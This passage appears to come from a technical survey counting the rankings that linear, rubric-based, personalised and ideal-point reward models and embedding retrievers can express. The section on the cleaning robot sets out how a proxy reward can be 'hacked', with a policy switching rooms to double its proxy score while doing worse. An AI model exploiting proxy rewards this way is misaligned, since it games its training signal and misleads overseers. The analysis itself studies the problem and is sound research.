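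Such multipliers exist whenever the model cannot express a ranking. According to Gordan's theorem, a result about linear inequalities that Nasipuri and colleagues apply here, exactly one of two things exists. Either there is a weight vector that makes every required gap positive, or there is a set of nonnegative multipliers, not all zero, such that the difference vectors, scaled by these multipliers, add up to zero. Nasipuri and colleagues interpret the multipliers as a flow from the preferred response to the other one in each pair. In the triangle, three units leave M and one arrives at each corner. The flow balances in that three times M's feature vector equals the sum of the corners' feature vectors.

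With n = d + 2 responses in general position, there is only one balance of this kind, apart from its scale, and it accounts for every missing ranking. For the quadrangle it is

3A + 3C = 5B + D.

Moving everything to one side gives A and C the coefficient 3, B the coefficient −5 and D the coefficient −1. Adding up the coefficients from the top of a ranking down tests whether the ranking is expressible. The order A, C, B, D has the running totals 3, 6, 1 and 0. None is negative, so they can serve as the multipliers that rule out the ranking. The order A, B, C, D has the running totals 3, −2, 1 and 0, which include both signs, so that ranking is expressible.

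This also explains why the share of missing rankings is 2/n when n = d + 2. Repeatedly moving the top response of any ranking to the bottom gives a family of n rankings. Exactly one of them has a running total that is never negative, the one that starts just after the original total's lowest point, and exactly one has a running total that is never positive. Two rankings out of every n are therefore missing, which is 12 of 24 for the quadrangle. In a parallelogram, where A + C = B + D, the running total can also return to zero partway through, which rules out four more rankings and leaves eight.

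A test with a fixed margin and a limit on the weights can reject an order that a linear head can express. Nasipuri and colleagues show that such a programme finds a solution only if the margin is no larger than the largest one attainable within the weight limit. For the three nearly aligned responses above, a test that required gaps of 0.1 and weights between −1 and 1 would reject the expressible order B, C, A. The multipliers avoid this problem because they exist only when no weights of any size produce the order.

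### Listing all the rankings

With two features, one can list the whole ranking set by rotating the weight vector, as in the earlier worked example. Asudeh and colleagues do this in time proportional to n² log n, mostly spent sorting the angles at which pairs tie. In one of their examples, a single parameter balances two citation measures in a ranking of computer science departments. As the parameter goes from 0 to 1, the top 100 departments appear in 336 different orders. If every pair swapped exactly once, each at a separate point, there would be 4,951 orders.

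With more features, one can insert the responses one at a time, as in the proof of Cover's recurrence. The procedure starts with the two rankings of two responses and stores a weight vector for each. To add a response, it finds the places where the response can go in each stored ranking. These places are consecutive, because the new response moves only one place at a time as the weight vector varies within that ranking's cone. The stored weight vector gives one place directly. The procedure then tests the neighbouring places with the linear programme above, stopping in each direction at the first failure.

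This wastes at most two tests per old ranking, so the total work grows roughly with the number of rankings found. Finding all 18,990 rankings for ten responses in general position with four features takes fewer than 50,000 small linear programmes, whereas testing every order would take 3.6 million.

General methods for listing the regions that hyperplanes cut space into also apply. *Functional design of efficient and parallelizable combinatorial generators using convolution* (2025) describes the reverse search of Avis and Fukuda, which starts in one region and moves to neighbouring regions by solving linear programmes. *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (2024) also discusses the simplest approach, which checks every way of choosing one side of each hyperplane. This makes sense when most combinations occur, but ten responses give 2^45 combinations,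 about 35 trillion, of which at most about 3.6 million are rankings.

### Sampling random weights

When there are too many rankings to list, one can draw random weight vectors, rank the responses with each and collect the distinct rankings. Drawing each weight independently from a normal distribution makes every direction equally likely, so the probability of getting a ranking on any draw is the fraction of directions that produce it. Each draw takes about nd multiplications and a sort, so thousands of draws take little compute.

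The number of distinct rankings found this way is a lower bound on the true count and can be far below it. Even if the 18,990 rankings of ten responses with four features all had equal shares, 10,000 draws would find only about 7,800 of them. In practice, the shares differ, and the same common rankings come up repeatedly. In the department example, the average share is 0.3%, but the largest is 2%. For the three nearly aligned responses, the rarest rankings each have a share of about 0.8%, so 100 draws would miss any given one almost half the time.

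Chen and Jagadish (2026) show in *The General Stability of Ranking* that, for a fixed number of features d, some layouts have a ranking that takes on the order of n^(2(d−1)) draws to find, about as many as there are rankings. If there are as many features as responses and each response has a 1 in its own feature and 0 elsewhere, all n! rankings have equal shares, so finding any particular one takes on the order of n! draws.

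Sampling is more useful for finding the rankings that take up the largest shares of weight space. *Responsible Scoring Mechanisms Through Function Sampling* (2019) uses 10,000 draws to list the 100 rankings with the largest shares around a reference vector. A large share does not mean that training a reward model is likely to produce that ranking, because training does not choose weights at random.

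Averaging 1/p over many draws, where p is the probability of the ranking drawn, would in principle remove the bias from the count. The average approaches the exact number of rankings because each ranking occurs with probability p and contributes 1/p when it does. With two features, p is an angle divided by a full turn, but with many features it is the share of space that a cone fills. That share is hard to compute, and a few very thin cones can dominate the average.

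### How hard exact counting is

With the number of features fixed, the rankings can be counted exactly in polynomial time for any layout. *Multi-parametric matroids* (2025) cites an algorithm by Edelsbrunner and colleagues that adds one hyperplane at a time and builds the division of d-dimensional space by q hyperplanes in time proportional to q^d. For a reward head with d features and n responses, q is at most n(n − 1)/2. This is impractical beyond a handful of features. With 100 responses and ten features, q^d can reach about 10^37.

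When the number of features grows with the number of responses, Cover's recurrence gives the count in a few lines of arithmetic if the features are in general position. For other layouts, the count depends on which ties force which other ties. *Algebraic and geometric methods in enumerative combinatorics* (2014) gives this count as the value at (2, 0) of the Tutte polynomial, which encodes these patterns of ties. *Average-case Complexity of Teaching Convex Polytopes via Halfspace Queries* (2020) notes that this dependence makes counting the regions of an arbitrary set of hyperplanes non-trivial.

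For arbitrary hyperplanes, this counting problem is #P-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. This is because it includes counting the ways to direct every link of a network without creating a cycle, which is known to be #P-hard. But a reward head's hyperplanes come from all the pairs among n points, and the hardness result does not automatically carry over to this special case.

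Chen and Jagadish prove that, for reward-style rankings, computing a single ranking's exact share of the weight space is #P-hard. They construct items for which one ranking occurs exactly when the weights satisfy a chosen list of comparisons, such as w₁ > w₂ and w₃ > w₂. By symmetry, that ranking's share is the number of orders of the d weights that agree with the list, divided by d!. Counting those orders is known to be #P-hard. Neither result settles how hard it is to count the expressible rankings of an arbitrary feature matrix with many features.

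## Rewards that add up points for criteria

Counting the rankings of an arbitrary feature matrix is hard, but one special layout has exact counts and is now common in practice. In rubric-based training, a language model acts as a judge and decides whether each response meets each of a list of yes-or-no criteria for the prompt. The reward is the number of points for the criteria met, divided by the total number of points available. If gₖ is 1 when the response meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is the number of points for that criterion, then with m criteria

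reward = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₘgₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ).

This is a linear reward head whose m features can only be 0 or 1. Dividing by the total does not affect the ranking.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from a reference answer and labels each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. *Autorubric* (2026) trains on prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) merges criteria proposed by several models, then checks some by program and the rest with a judge. Rubrics can also change during training, as they do in DR Tulu, a system cited in *Rubrics on Trial* (2026). The points usually come with the rubric and are not learned from comparisons, so the ranking set contains the rankings that a rubric's author can produce by choosing the points.

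Some criteria describe faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives these a negative weight w and awards |w| points to responses that avoid the fault. This is the same as giving positive points to the criterion "avoids the fault", so positive weights cover this case too. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall instead cancels the credit for the answer and for all the positive criteria. A sum of points can't reproduce this veto, because the other criteria count only if the response avoids the pitfall.

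### Three criteria

Suppose a rubric asks whether a response is accurate (A), cites its sources (C) and is short (S). Each criterion is either met or not, so there are eight kinds of response and 8! = 40,320 ways to rank them. The table shows the total points for each kind under two choices of weights.

| Criteria met | A = 5, C = 3, S = 1 | A = 4, C = 3, S = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, S | 9 | 9 |
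| A, C | 8 | 7 |
| A, S | 6 | 6 |
| A | 5 | 4 |
| C, S | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| S | 1 | 2 |
| none | 0 | 0 |

The two rankings differ only in whether a response that is only accurate (A) beats an inaccurate one that is short and cites its sources (CS). Once A is worth more than C and C more than S, every other comparison is determined, because meeting an extra criterion always adds points and criteria that two responses share cancel. For example, AC beats AS because C beats S. The weights can be in any of 3! = 6 orders, and in each order the two smaller weights together either outweigh the largest or do not. Positive weights can therefore express 6 × 2 = 12 rankings, or one in every 3,360 possible rankings.

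Many of the other rankings are ones nobody would want, such as those that put a response meeting no criteria first. A fairer comparison is with the 48 rankings in which meeting extra criteria always helps. Positive weights can express 12 of these, or a quarter. *Computing linear extensions for polynomial posets subject to algebraic constraints* (2020) finds the same 12 with an algorithm that does not need to list all 48 first.

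Some of the missing 36 orderings are reasonable. Raters might prefer sources to brevity when an answer is accurate, but prefer brevity when it is wrong because they think sources add little to a wrong answer. They then rank AC above AS and S above C. Adding up points can't produce both rankings, because the first requires C to have more points than S and the second requires the opposite.

If the author may also choose the signs of the weights, each of the 2³ = 8 sign combinations gives 12 rankings, for a total of 96. Eight feature vectors in general position with three features would allow 646 rankings. The count is lower here because the eight kinds of response are the corners of a cube, and the 28 pairs of corners lie along only 13 directions.

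### Four or more criteria

Mathematicians had already counted these rankings in probability theory. If the points are divided by their total, they can be treated as the probabilities of m separate outcomes, one for each criterion. The reward of a response is then the probability that one of the outcomes for the criteria it meets occurs. The rankings of the 2ᵐ kinds of response that points can produce are therefore the same as the rankings of events, from least to most likely, that numerical probabilities can produce.

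The statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed an obvious rule for such a ranking. If one response beats another, it should still do so when both also meet a further criterion that neither met before. The raters in the example break this rule. A ranking is called consistent here if it follows the rule and puts the response that meets no criteria last. Every ranking that comes from positive points is consistent, and in 1951 de Finetti asked whether every consistent ranking comes from points. Snow, in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, calls the idea that they all do "false but evocative". Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a counterexample in 1959 with five outcomes, which correspond to criteria here.

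In *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*, Maclagan counted both kinds of ranking by computer for up to seven criteria. Her counts are for one fixed order of the single criteria, so the totals below are her counts multiplied by m!. The column for rankings in which extra criteria always help comes from *Counterexamples to conjectures about Subset Takeaway and counting linear extensions* (2017).

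| Criteria | Kinds of response | Extra criteria always help | Consistent | Expressible with positive points | Expressible share of consistent rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 48 | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 1,680,384 | 336 | 336 | 100% |
| 5 | 32 | 1.5 × 10^19 | 65,520 | 61,920 | 95% |
| 6 | 64 | 1.4 × 10^53 | 121,999,680 | 89,414,640 | 73% |
| 7 | 128 | 6.3 × 10^137 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 38% |

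If weights can be positive or negative, the expressible counts are 2ᵐ times as large, according to OEIS's *Number of comparative probability orderings on all subsets of n elements*. Maclagan leaves open whether the share in the last column eventually falls to zero.

With seven criteria, about the average in *Autorubric*, the points can express about 2^40 rankings, so specifying one takes about 40 bits. Specifying an arbitrary ranking of the 128 kinds of response takes 716 bits. Fine and Gill (1976) showed in *The Enumeration of Comparative Probability Relations* that the number of expressible rankings for m criteria grows roughly like 3^(αm²), with α between about 0.79 and 1. The bits needed to specify an expressible ranking therefore grow with the square of the number of criteria, while the bits needed for an arbitrary ranking more than double with each added criterion.

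### A consistent ranking that no points produce

Maclagan gives a complete consistent ranking for five criteria that no points can produce. Four of its comparisons are enough to prove this:

- criteria 1 and 2 beat criterion 4
- criteria 1 and 4 beat criteria 2 and 3
- criteria 2 and 4 beat criteria 1 and 5
- criteria 3 and 5 beat criteria 1, 2 and 4

Criteria 1, 2 and 4 each appear twice among the four winners and twice among the four losers, and criteria 3 and 5 appear once in each group. The two groups therefore have the same total score whatever points the criteria are worth, so no choice of points can make every winner score more than its loser.

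Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved that this is the only way a consistent ranking can fail. As stated in *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko, 2011), a consistent ranking comes from points if and only if there is no list of its comparisons in which each criterion appears equally often on both sides. Such a list is the kind of balance described earlier for general feature vectors, with each comparison's multiplier equal to the number of times it appears. According to *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures* (Slinko, 2007), if a consistent ranking does not come from points, there is always such a list with at most m + 1 different comparisons. For a five-item rubric, six different comparisons are therefore enough to show that a ranking is impossible.

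Points can still come close to Maclagan's ranking. If criteria 1 to 5 are worth 7, 10, 16, 20 and 22 points, four of the 496 pairs are in the wrong order. These are criterion 4 against criteria 1 and 2 together, and the same comparison with criterion 3, criterion 5 or both added to each side. If the criteria are worth 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 points, no pair is in the wrong order, but nine pairs tie. *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) notes that for every consistent ranking with five criteria, some choice of points reverses no pair, if ties are allowed, but that no such choice exists for some rankings with six criteria.

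### Responses in one training group

Training rarely involves all 2ᵐ kinds of response at once. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) sampled eight responses per prompt and found that between 52% and 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and the model, got the same verdict for every response in a group. Such criteria don't affect the ranking, so a rubric with seven criteria would have only about one to three that separate the responses. With three, there are at most eight kinds of response, and positive points can put them in at most 12 strict orders.

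If all the weights must be positive, the rank-capacity of a rubric with m criteria is m, one less than for a linear head with m features and weights of either sign. Positive weights can put m responses in any order if each response meets a different single criterion. With m + 1 responses, some ranking is always impossible. If weights of either sign could produce every ranking, each criterion's weight would equal a fixed combination of the m + 1 rewards, with coefficients that add up to zero. A ranking that puts the responses with negative coefficients above all the others would then require a negative weight.

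### The cleaning robot

A rubric may have the right criteria but give them the wrong points. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans, so the eight possible sets of rooms correspond to the eight kinds of response above.

Suppose a robot cleans rooms, and the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but training uses a proxy in which each is worth 1. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 under the proxy and has a true value of 3. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom earns 2 under the proxy but has a true value of 2.5. If the robot switches from the kitchen to the other two rooms, it doubles its proxy reward while doing a worse job. A policy here is a choice of rooms to clean. Skalse and colleagues call a pair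 of reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in strictly opposite orders.

The two rewards disagree on only this one of the 28 pairs of room sets, not counting ties, but one disagreement is enough to make them hackable. If the kitchen is worth 2 instead of 3, the attic and bedroom together are worth more than the kitchen, and the two rewards are unhackable. Positive weights can express 12 strict rankings. The six in which the two smaller weights together outweigh the largest are unhackable with respect to equal weights. With seven criteria, equal points are unhackable only if the four least valuable criteria are together worth at least as much as the three most valuable.

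This is possible because the proxy can tie two sets that the true reward separates. If neither reward has ties, the two are unhackable only when they give the same ranking. Two rewards count as hackable if a harmful switch exists, whether or not training would find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this conservative definition weakens their conclusions about using learned rewards.

The value of a policy that takes many actions over time is also a weighted sum of features. Each feature is the expected number of times the policy visits a pair of a state and an action, with later visits counting less, and its weight is the reward for that pair. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some orderings of policies do not come from any reward that depends only on the current step. In one of its examples, there are two states with two actions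 each, and the goal is to make the two policies that choose a different action in each state better than the two that choose the same action in both. If both desired policies are optimal, so are the other two. When the actions do not affect which state comes next, the four policies form a parallelogram like the one described earlier, so the two pairs have equal total value. The paper also shows that a linear programme can determine in polynomial time whether a given ordering is expressible.

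Policies that choose actions at random make hackability harder to avoid. Skalse and colleagues prove that when these policies are included, any two reward functions are hackable unless they order the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

### Ties and coarse scores

The ranking counts above exclude ties, but checklist scores often tie. An unweighted checklist of m items has only m + 1 possible scores, from 0 to m, and a judge that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10 has ten. Such a judge must give at least two of any eleven responses the same score, so its rank-capacity is at most ten, however good its judgement.

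An ordering with ties sorts the responses into levels. To count the orderings of n responses with exactly j levels, divide the responses into j nonempty groups and then put the groups in order. The number of ways to form the groups is the Stirling number of the second kind, S(n, j), and there are j! ways to order them. The number of orderings with at most k levels is therefore

1! · S(n, 1) + 2! · S(n, 2) + … + k! · S(n, k).

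Four responses have 75 possible orderings including ties, of which 1, 14, 36 and 24 have one, two, three and four distinct scores. A two-item checklist has three possible scores, so it can express 1 + 14 + 36 = 51 of these orderings and none of the 24 strict rankings. For eight responses, a three-item checklist can express 46,875 of 545,835 orderings. These totals include every ordering that the judge's decisions could produce. Once the judge has decided which items each response meets, an unweighted checklist gives exactly one ordering because it has no weights to adjust.

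Ties are common even with several criteria. If responses meet each of seven criteria independently half the time, two responses get the same unweighted score 21% of the time. If only three criteria vary, the figure is 31%. Different weights can break these ties, but they break fewer if every criterion with the same label, such as Essential or Important, gets the same points. With three Essential, two Important and two Optional criteria, there are at most 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 different totals for the 128 combinations of criteria a response can meet.

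GRPO treats tied responses identically, so training cannot favour one over the other. Yazdani and colleagues reduce ties by treating criteria like exam questions, which differ in difficulty and in how well they separate good responses from bad. Their reward is the level of quality that best explains which criteria a response met and missed. If the probability of meeting a criterion follows a logistic curve, the ranking again depends only on a weighted sum, and the counts above apply. With the normal curve they chose, the effect of one criterion depends on which others the response meets, so two criteria can swap in importance, as they do for the raters who care about sources only in accurate answers. In a comparison where all criteria separated responses equally well, the normal curve distinguished 83% of the pairs of responses that met the same number of criteria on a medical dataset and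 39% on a science dataset, while the logistic curve left them all tied.

The effect on training was mixed. Averaged over four datasets, a language model with four billion parameters met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than it did when trained with ordinary rubric points. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each figure comes from a single training run per condition.

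## The rankings a population of users can hold

A rubric uses the same point values for every user, but one user may prefer short answers while another wants sources. A personalised reward model accounts for this by giving each user u a separate weight vector w_u, while the features x of a response stay the same for all users. User u's reward for the response is then w_u·x.

Each user's weight vector lies in one of the cones counted earlier, so the population can hold at most Q(n, d) different rankings of n responses, however many users there are. With ten responses and three features, the limit is 1,742. If a million people use such a model, at least 575 of them must share the same ranking.

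The rewards form a table with one row per user and one column per response. With d features, this table has rank at most d, so researchers call such models low-rank. A small d helps in practice because a new user provides only a few comparisons, and estimating more weights takes more comparisons.

The d features can be shared reward models, where each user's reward is a blend of them. If the blending weights must be positive and add up to one, the users can hold fewer rankings. With two shared rewards, moving weight from one to the other swaps each pair of responses at most once. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so they have at most 46 rankings, compared with 90 when the weights can have either sign.

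A neural network that computes the weights from a user's history does not raise the limit. Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction*, study a problem with the same structure, in which a model ranks the objects that might complete a fact, such as the diseases a drug might treat. All queries share the same object vectors, and each query has its own vector, as each user does here. They prove that a model needs n − 1 dimensions to produce every ranking of n objects, the same as with a linear head, no matter how powerful the network that computes the query vectors is.

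For a reward model that ranks eight samples per prompt, seven features are enough for users to hold every possible ranking. With five features, they can hold about 35% of the rankings. Training the features as well as the weights can change which rankings users can hold, so a model may fit its actual users well even though it could not fit every possible population.

### Users with an ideal point

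In an ideal-point model, each user has a preferred position in feature space and prefers whichever response is nearer to it. If the only feature is length, a user whose ideal is 300 words prefers a 250-word response to both a 500-word one and a 100-word one. No linear head on length can express both preferences. Psychologists call this the unfolding model, and *Application of Arrangement Theory to Unfolding Models* (Kamiya, Takemura and Tokushige, 2010) mentions its use in marketing and voting research.

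Two responses tie for users who are equally far from both, and these users form the perpendicular bisector of the line between the responses. The bisectors of all the pairs divide the space of possible users into regions, one for each ranking. The theorem of Good and Tideman, whose voters rank candidates by distance, gives the number of regions for n responses in general position with d features as

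c(n, n) + c(n, n − 1) + … + c(n, n − d),

where c(n, k) is the Stirling number from the closed form for linear heads. Four responses with two features have 1 + 6 + 11 = 18 rankings, compared with 12 for linear weights.

The difference comes from one extra feature. The squared distance from a user at u to a response at x is ‖u‖² − 2u·x + ‖x‖². The first term is the same for every response, so ranking by nearness is the same as ranking by 2u·x − ‖x‖². This is a linear reward on d + 1 features, the original d and the squared length ‖x‖², whose weight is always −1.

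In the example, the lifted responses have three features, and a linear head on them can express all 24 rankings. Ideal-point users have weights only in the half of weight space where the last weight is negative. The plane where the last weight is zero passes through 12 of the 24 cones, because only the original two features count there and they give 12 rankings. The other 12 cones form six opposite pairs, with one cone of each pair in the users' half, so users can hold 12 + 6 = 18 rankings. The same argument gives (Q(n, d + 1) + Q(n, d))/2 rankings in general.

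In the space of users, the 12 linear rankings belong to regions that extend to infinity, because a user very far away in some direction ranks the responses as a linear head with weights in that direction would. The other six rankings belong to bounded regions, which Kamiya and colleagues count with the alternating sum 11 − 6 + 1.

For the earlier responses A = (4, 1), B = (3, 3), C = (1, 4) and D = (0, 0), a user with ideal point (1.5, 1.6) has squared distances of 4.21 to B, 4.81 to D, 6.01 to C and 6.61 to A. This user ranks them B, D, C, A, an order that no linear weights produce. No ideal point gives the reverse order, A, C, D, B. Since 3A + 3C = 5B + D, three times the sum of the squared distances to A and C is always 12 more than five times the squared distance to B plus the squared distance to D. If A and C were the two nearest responses, the first total would have to be smaller than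 the second.

The table shows the largest number of rankings of ten responses under each of the three kinds of personalised model.

| d | Weights of either sign on d features | Weighted averages of d shared rewards | Ideal points with d features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 90 | 46 | 916 |
| 3 | 1,742 | 916 | 10,366 |
| 4 | 18,990 | 10,366 | 73,639 |

Weighted averages of d + 1 shared rewards allow as many rankings as ideal points with d features, because both describe a user by d free numbers and both correspond to a flat slice through the weight space of d + 1 features. Ideal-point models and linear weights on d features both have a rank-capacity of d + 1. With d + 2 responses, an ideal-point model cannot express 1/(d + 2) of the rankings, compared with 2/(d + 2) for linear weights.

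Any response can rank first for an ideal-point user whose ideal point is at that response. This removes the linear head's limitation in best-of-n sampling, where a response surrounded by others can never be selected. Such a response still cannot rank last, because the farthest response from any point is always a corner of the convex hull. If a developer scales all feature vectors to length one, the extra feature, squared length, is constant, and the model can express only the same rankings as linear weights.

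The number of possible rankings also depends on how the responses are spaced. Carbonero and colleagues prove that n distinct points always allow at least 2n − 2 rankings by distance, and that equally spaced points on a line reach this minimum. Ten responses of 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000 words therefore allow only 18 rankings by length, because many pairs have the same midpoint. Uneven spacing can allow the maximum of 46, and the spacing determines which 46 rankings are possible. For ten responses in a fixed order along a line, the formula of Kamiya and colleagues gives 2,241,662,282 different sets of rankings.

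### Choosing the best k responses

Many uses of a reward model need only each user's best few responses, in any order. In the example, linear users can have only four of the six possible pairs as their top two. No linear user's top two are A and C, or B and D.

This restriction disappears with surprisingly few features. *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that 2k features are enough to make every set of up to k responses some user's top choices, for any number of responses. One construction gives each response a different number t and the features t, t², …, t²ᵏ. For a user who wants the set S, the reward is minus the product of (t − tᵢ)² over all responses i in S. This is a polynomial of degree at most 2k in t, so apart from a constant it is a weighted sum of the features. It equals zero for the responses in S and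 is negative for all others.

Four features are enough for every pair out of a million responses to be some user's top two, but producing every full ranking of those responses would take 999,999. Results cited in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) also imply that at least 2k features are needed for every set of k out of n responses to be some user's top k, once n is at least 3k + 1.

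The differences in reward can be extremely small. For 100 responses, k = 2, five features and vectors of length one, Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee a margin of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. At that margin, a small rounding error in the features would change which responses a user sees.

### Requiring a visible gap

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, ask how many dimensions a model needs when the gap must be large enough to survive such errors. They study document search, in which an embedding model turns each query and each document into a vector and returns the documents with the largest inner products. The mathematics is the same as for a personalised linear reward model, with users in place of queries and responses in place of documents.

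Suppose all vectors have length one, and a user with vector u_S gives every response in a set S of size k a reward at least 2γ higher than every response outside it. The number of different sets that users can hold in this way is at most

(1 + 1/γ)ᵈ.

To prove this, take two different sets S and T, a response i that is only in S and a response j that is only in T. Then u_S·(vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 2γ and u_T·(vⱼ − vᵢ) ≥ 2γ, where vᵢ and vⱼ are the responses' feature vectors. Adding the two inequalities gives

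(u_S − u_T)·(vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ.

Since vᵢ and vⱼ have length one, their difference has length at most 2, so u_S and u_T must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the user vectors therefore do not overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the dth power of its radius, so N such balls can fit only if Nγᵈ ≤ (1 + γ)ᵈ, which gives the bound.

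With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical in practice, ten dimensions allow at most 26 billion sets, and realizing every pair out of a million documents takes at least 12 dimensions. They also calculate that realizing every set of 100 out of a million would take at least 425 dimensions, but with γ = 0.1 no number of dimensions is enough. Wang, Yin and colleagues show that when n is much larger than k, the largest gap that all the sets of size k can have at once is about 1/√k. This falls below the required 0.2 at around k = 25, and for k = 100 it is 0.1.

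For gaps close to this ceiling, Bangachev and colleagues prove that a dimension proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient. For a given k, doubling the number of documents therefore raises the required dimension by only a fixed amount. They suggest this is why search over billions of items works with about a thousand dimensions.

The packing argument also works for full rankings, which the theorem of Weller and colleagues does not cover. Suppose every user's ranking has a score gap of at least 2γ between neighbouring responses. Two users with different rankings order at least one pair of responses differently, and the rest of the proof holds with that pair as i and j. The users can therefore hold at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ distinct rankings.

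For 100 responses with three features and γ = 0.005, the adapted bound gives about 8.1 million rankings, a third of the 24.2 million that Cover's count gives when no gap is required. The bound does not help determine how many features are needed to express all n! rankings. The n − 1 gaps between neighbouring rewards must fit between −1 and 1, so 1/γ is at least n − 1. The bound therefore always requires fewer than the n − 1 features given by the exact count.

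All n! rankings can have at least the same gap between neighbouring responses only if that gap is quite small. Averaging over the rankings shows that it can be at most √12 / ((n − 1)√(n + 1)). Unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle or tetrahedron) reach this maximum with n − 1 features. For ten responses, the maximum is 0.116. If the only requirement is that any one of the ten can come first, the gap can be 1.11.

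### Optimizing the vectors directly

Weller and colleagues also tested the limits by experiment. They trained a unit vector for each query and document directly, without a language model. Each pair of documents was the right answer to one query. They trained the vectors on exactly these queries, adding documents one at a time until training could no longer get every query right.

With 18 dimensions, training failed at 99 documents, and with 19 it failed at 109, so 100 documents took 19 dimensions. Across 4 to 45 dimensions, the number of documents at which training failed closely followed the curve

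−10.53 + 4.03d + 0.052d² + 0.0037d³.

Extrapolating the curve far beyond the data gives about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. Weller and colleagues reasoned that if freely chosen vectors cannot solve the task, no real embedding model can.

However, the construction with powers of t shows that suitable vectors exist in five dimensions, one more than 2k because the vectors must have unit length. The experiment measured what the training procedure could find. Bangachev and colleagues repeated it with two loss functions. InfoNCE, which Weller and colleagues had used, makes all the documents compete for each query and gave similar results. A sigmoid loss, which treats each query–document pair as a separate yes-or-no question, succeeded with close to five dimensions almost regardless of the number of documents.

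Wang, Yin and colleagues found something similar when they fixed each query vector at the average of its documents' vectors. The dimension needed grew only logarithmically with the number of documents, even though this method leaves far fewer numbers to adjust. Neither the original experiment nor the repetition with two losses used the Bradley–Terry loss of reward modelling, so they do not show how many dimensions a personalised reward model would need in practice.

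### Search models on the LIMIT benchmark

Weller and colleagues built LIMIT to test real embedding models. It contains 50,000 short profiles, each listing things a person likes, and 1,000 queries, each asking who likes a certain thing. Each query has exactly two correct profiles. These pairs all come from the same 46 profiles and cover nearly all of their 1,035 possible pairings.

The best model that used a single vector per text placed 18.9% of the correct profiles in its top 100 results, while BM25, an older method that matches words, placed 93.6% there. Even with only the 46 relevant profiles to search, the best single-vector model placed just 54.3% of the correct profiles in its top two, although freely optimized vectors had solved a task of that size with 12 dimensions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, read all 46 profiles and all the queries at once and answered every query correctly.

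S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point out that five dimensions suffice for LIMIT, so dimension cannot explain these scores. They attribute much of the failure to the unusual form of the texts. Training on similar data raised the share of correct profiles ranked in the top ten from about 1% to 40%. Weller and colleagues had reached only 2.8% with such training, but they trained on attributes that did not appear in the test. In the experiments by S and colleagues, multi-vector models, which keep a separate vector for each token of a text, went from 40% to 98%.

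Small sets of correct answers are also a favourable case. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) construct queries and documents for which single vectors must be exponentially large to rank the relevant documents above the others, while multi-vector representations of moderate size suffice. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) is closer to the case of a personalised reward model. It concerns comparisons of the form "this item is nearer to that one than to the other", which an ideal-point user makes when choosing between two responses. It proves that with too few dimensions, no embedding can guarantee better than the 50% accuracy that a single dimension always achieves, even on some comparisons that a larger space would fit perfectly.

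For most existing search tasks, though, the document vectors do not seem to be the obstacle. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, froze the document vectors and searched separately for the best vector for each query, using a version of the linear test for a ranking that tolerates some violations. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these query vectors found at least 95% of the relevant documents. Trained query encoders, which compute a vector from a query's text, rarely found more than half. On LIMIT, a fine-tuned single-vector model answered its training queries perfectly but put only 6.8% of the correct profiles in its top two for new queries. A multi-vector model reached 99.8%.

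A personalised reward model that predicts a user's weights from their history could have the same problem and fail to find suitable weights even when they exist for every user. The results from search only make this plausible, because a user's history is a different kind of input from a search query. Wikum and colleagues also prove that finding the right vectors can be computationally hard. In a task they constructed, a small neural network can compute perfect query vectors, but any method that learns only from averages over the training data, as gradient descent on batches does under certain conditions, needs exponentially many averages to beat random guessing. An algorithm that looks at the examples one by one can solve the same task quickly with linear algebra.

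## Nonlinear reward models and the role of capacity

The counts so far apply to rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, or to close variants. Training the whole network changes the feature vectors, so Cover's formula no longer applies. No comparable exact count exists for such networks, but there are upper bounds on the number of rankings and constructions that show how few weights can be enough.

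### Counting bits

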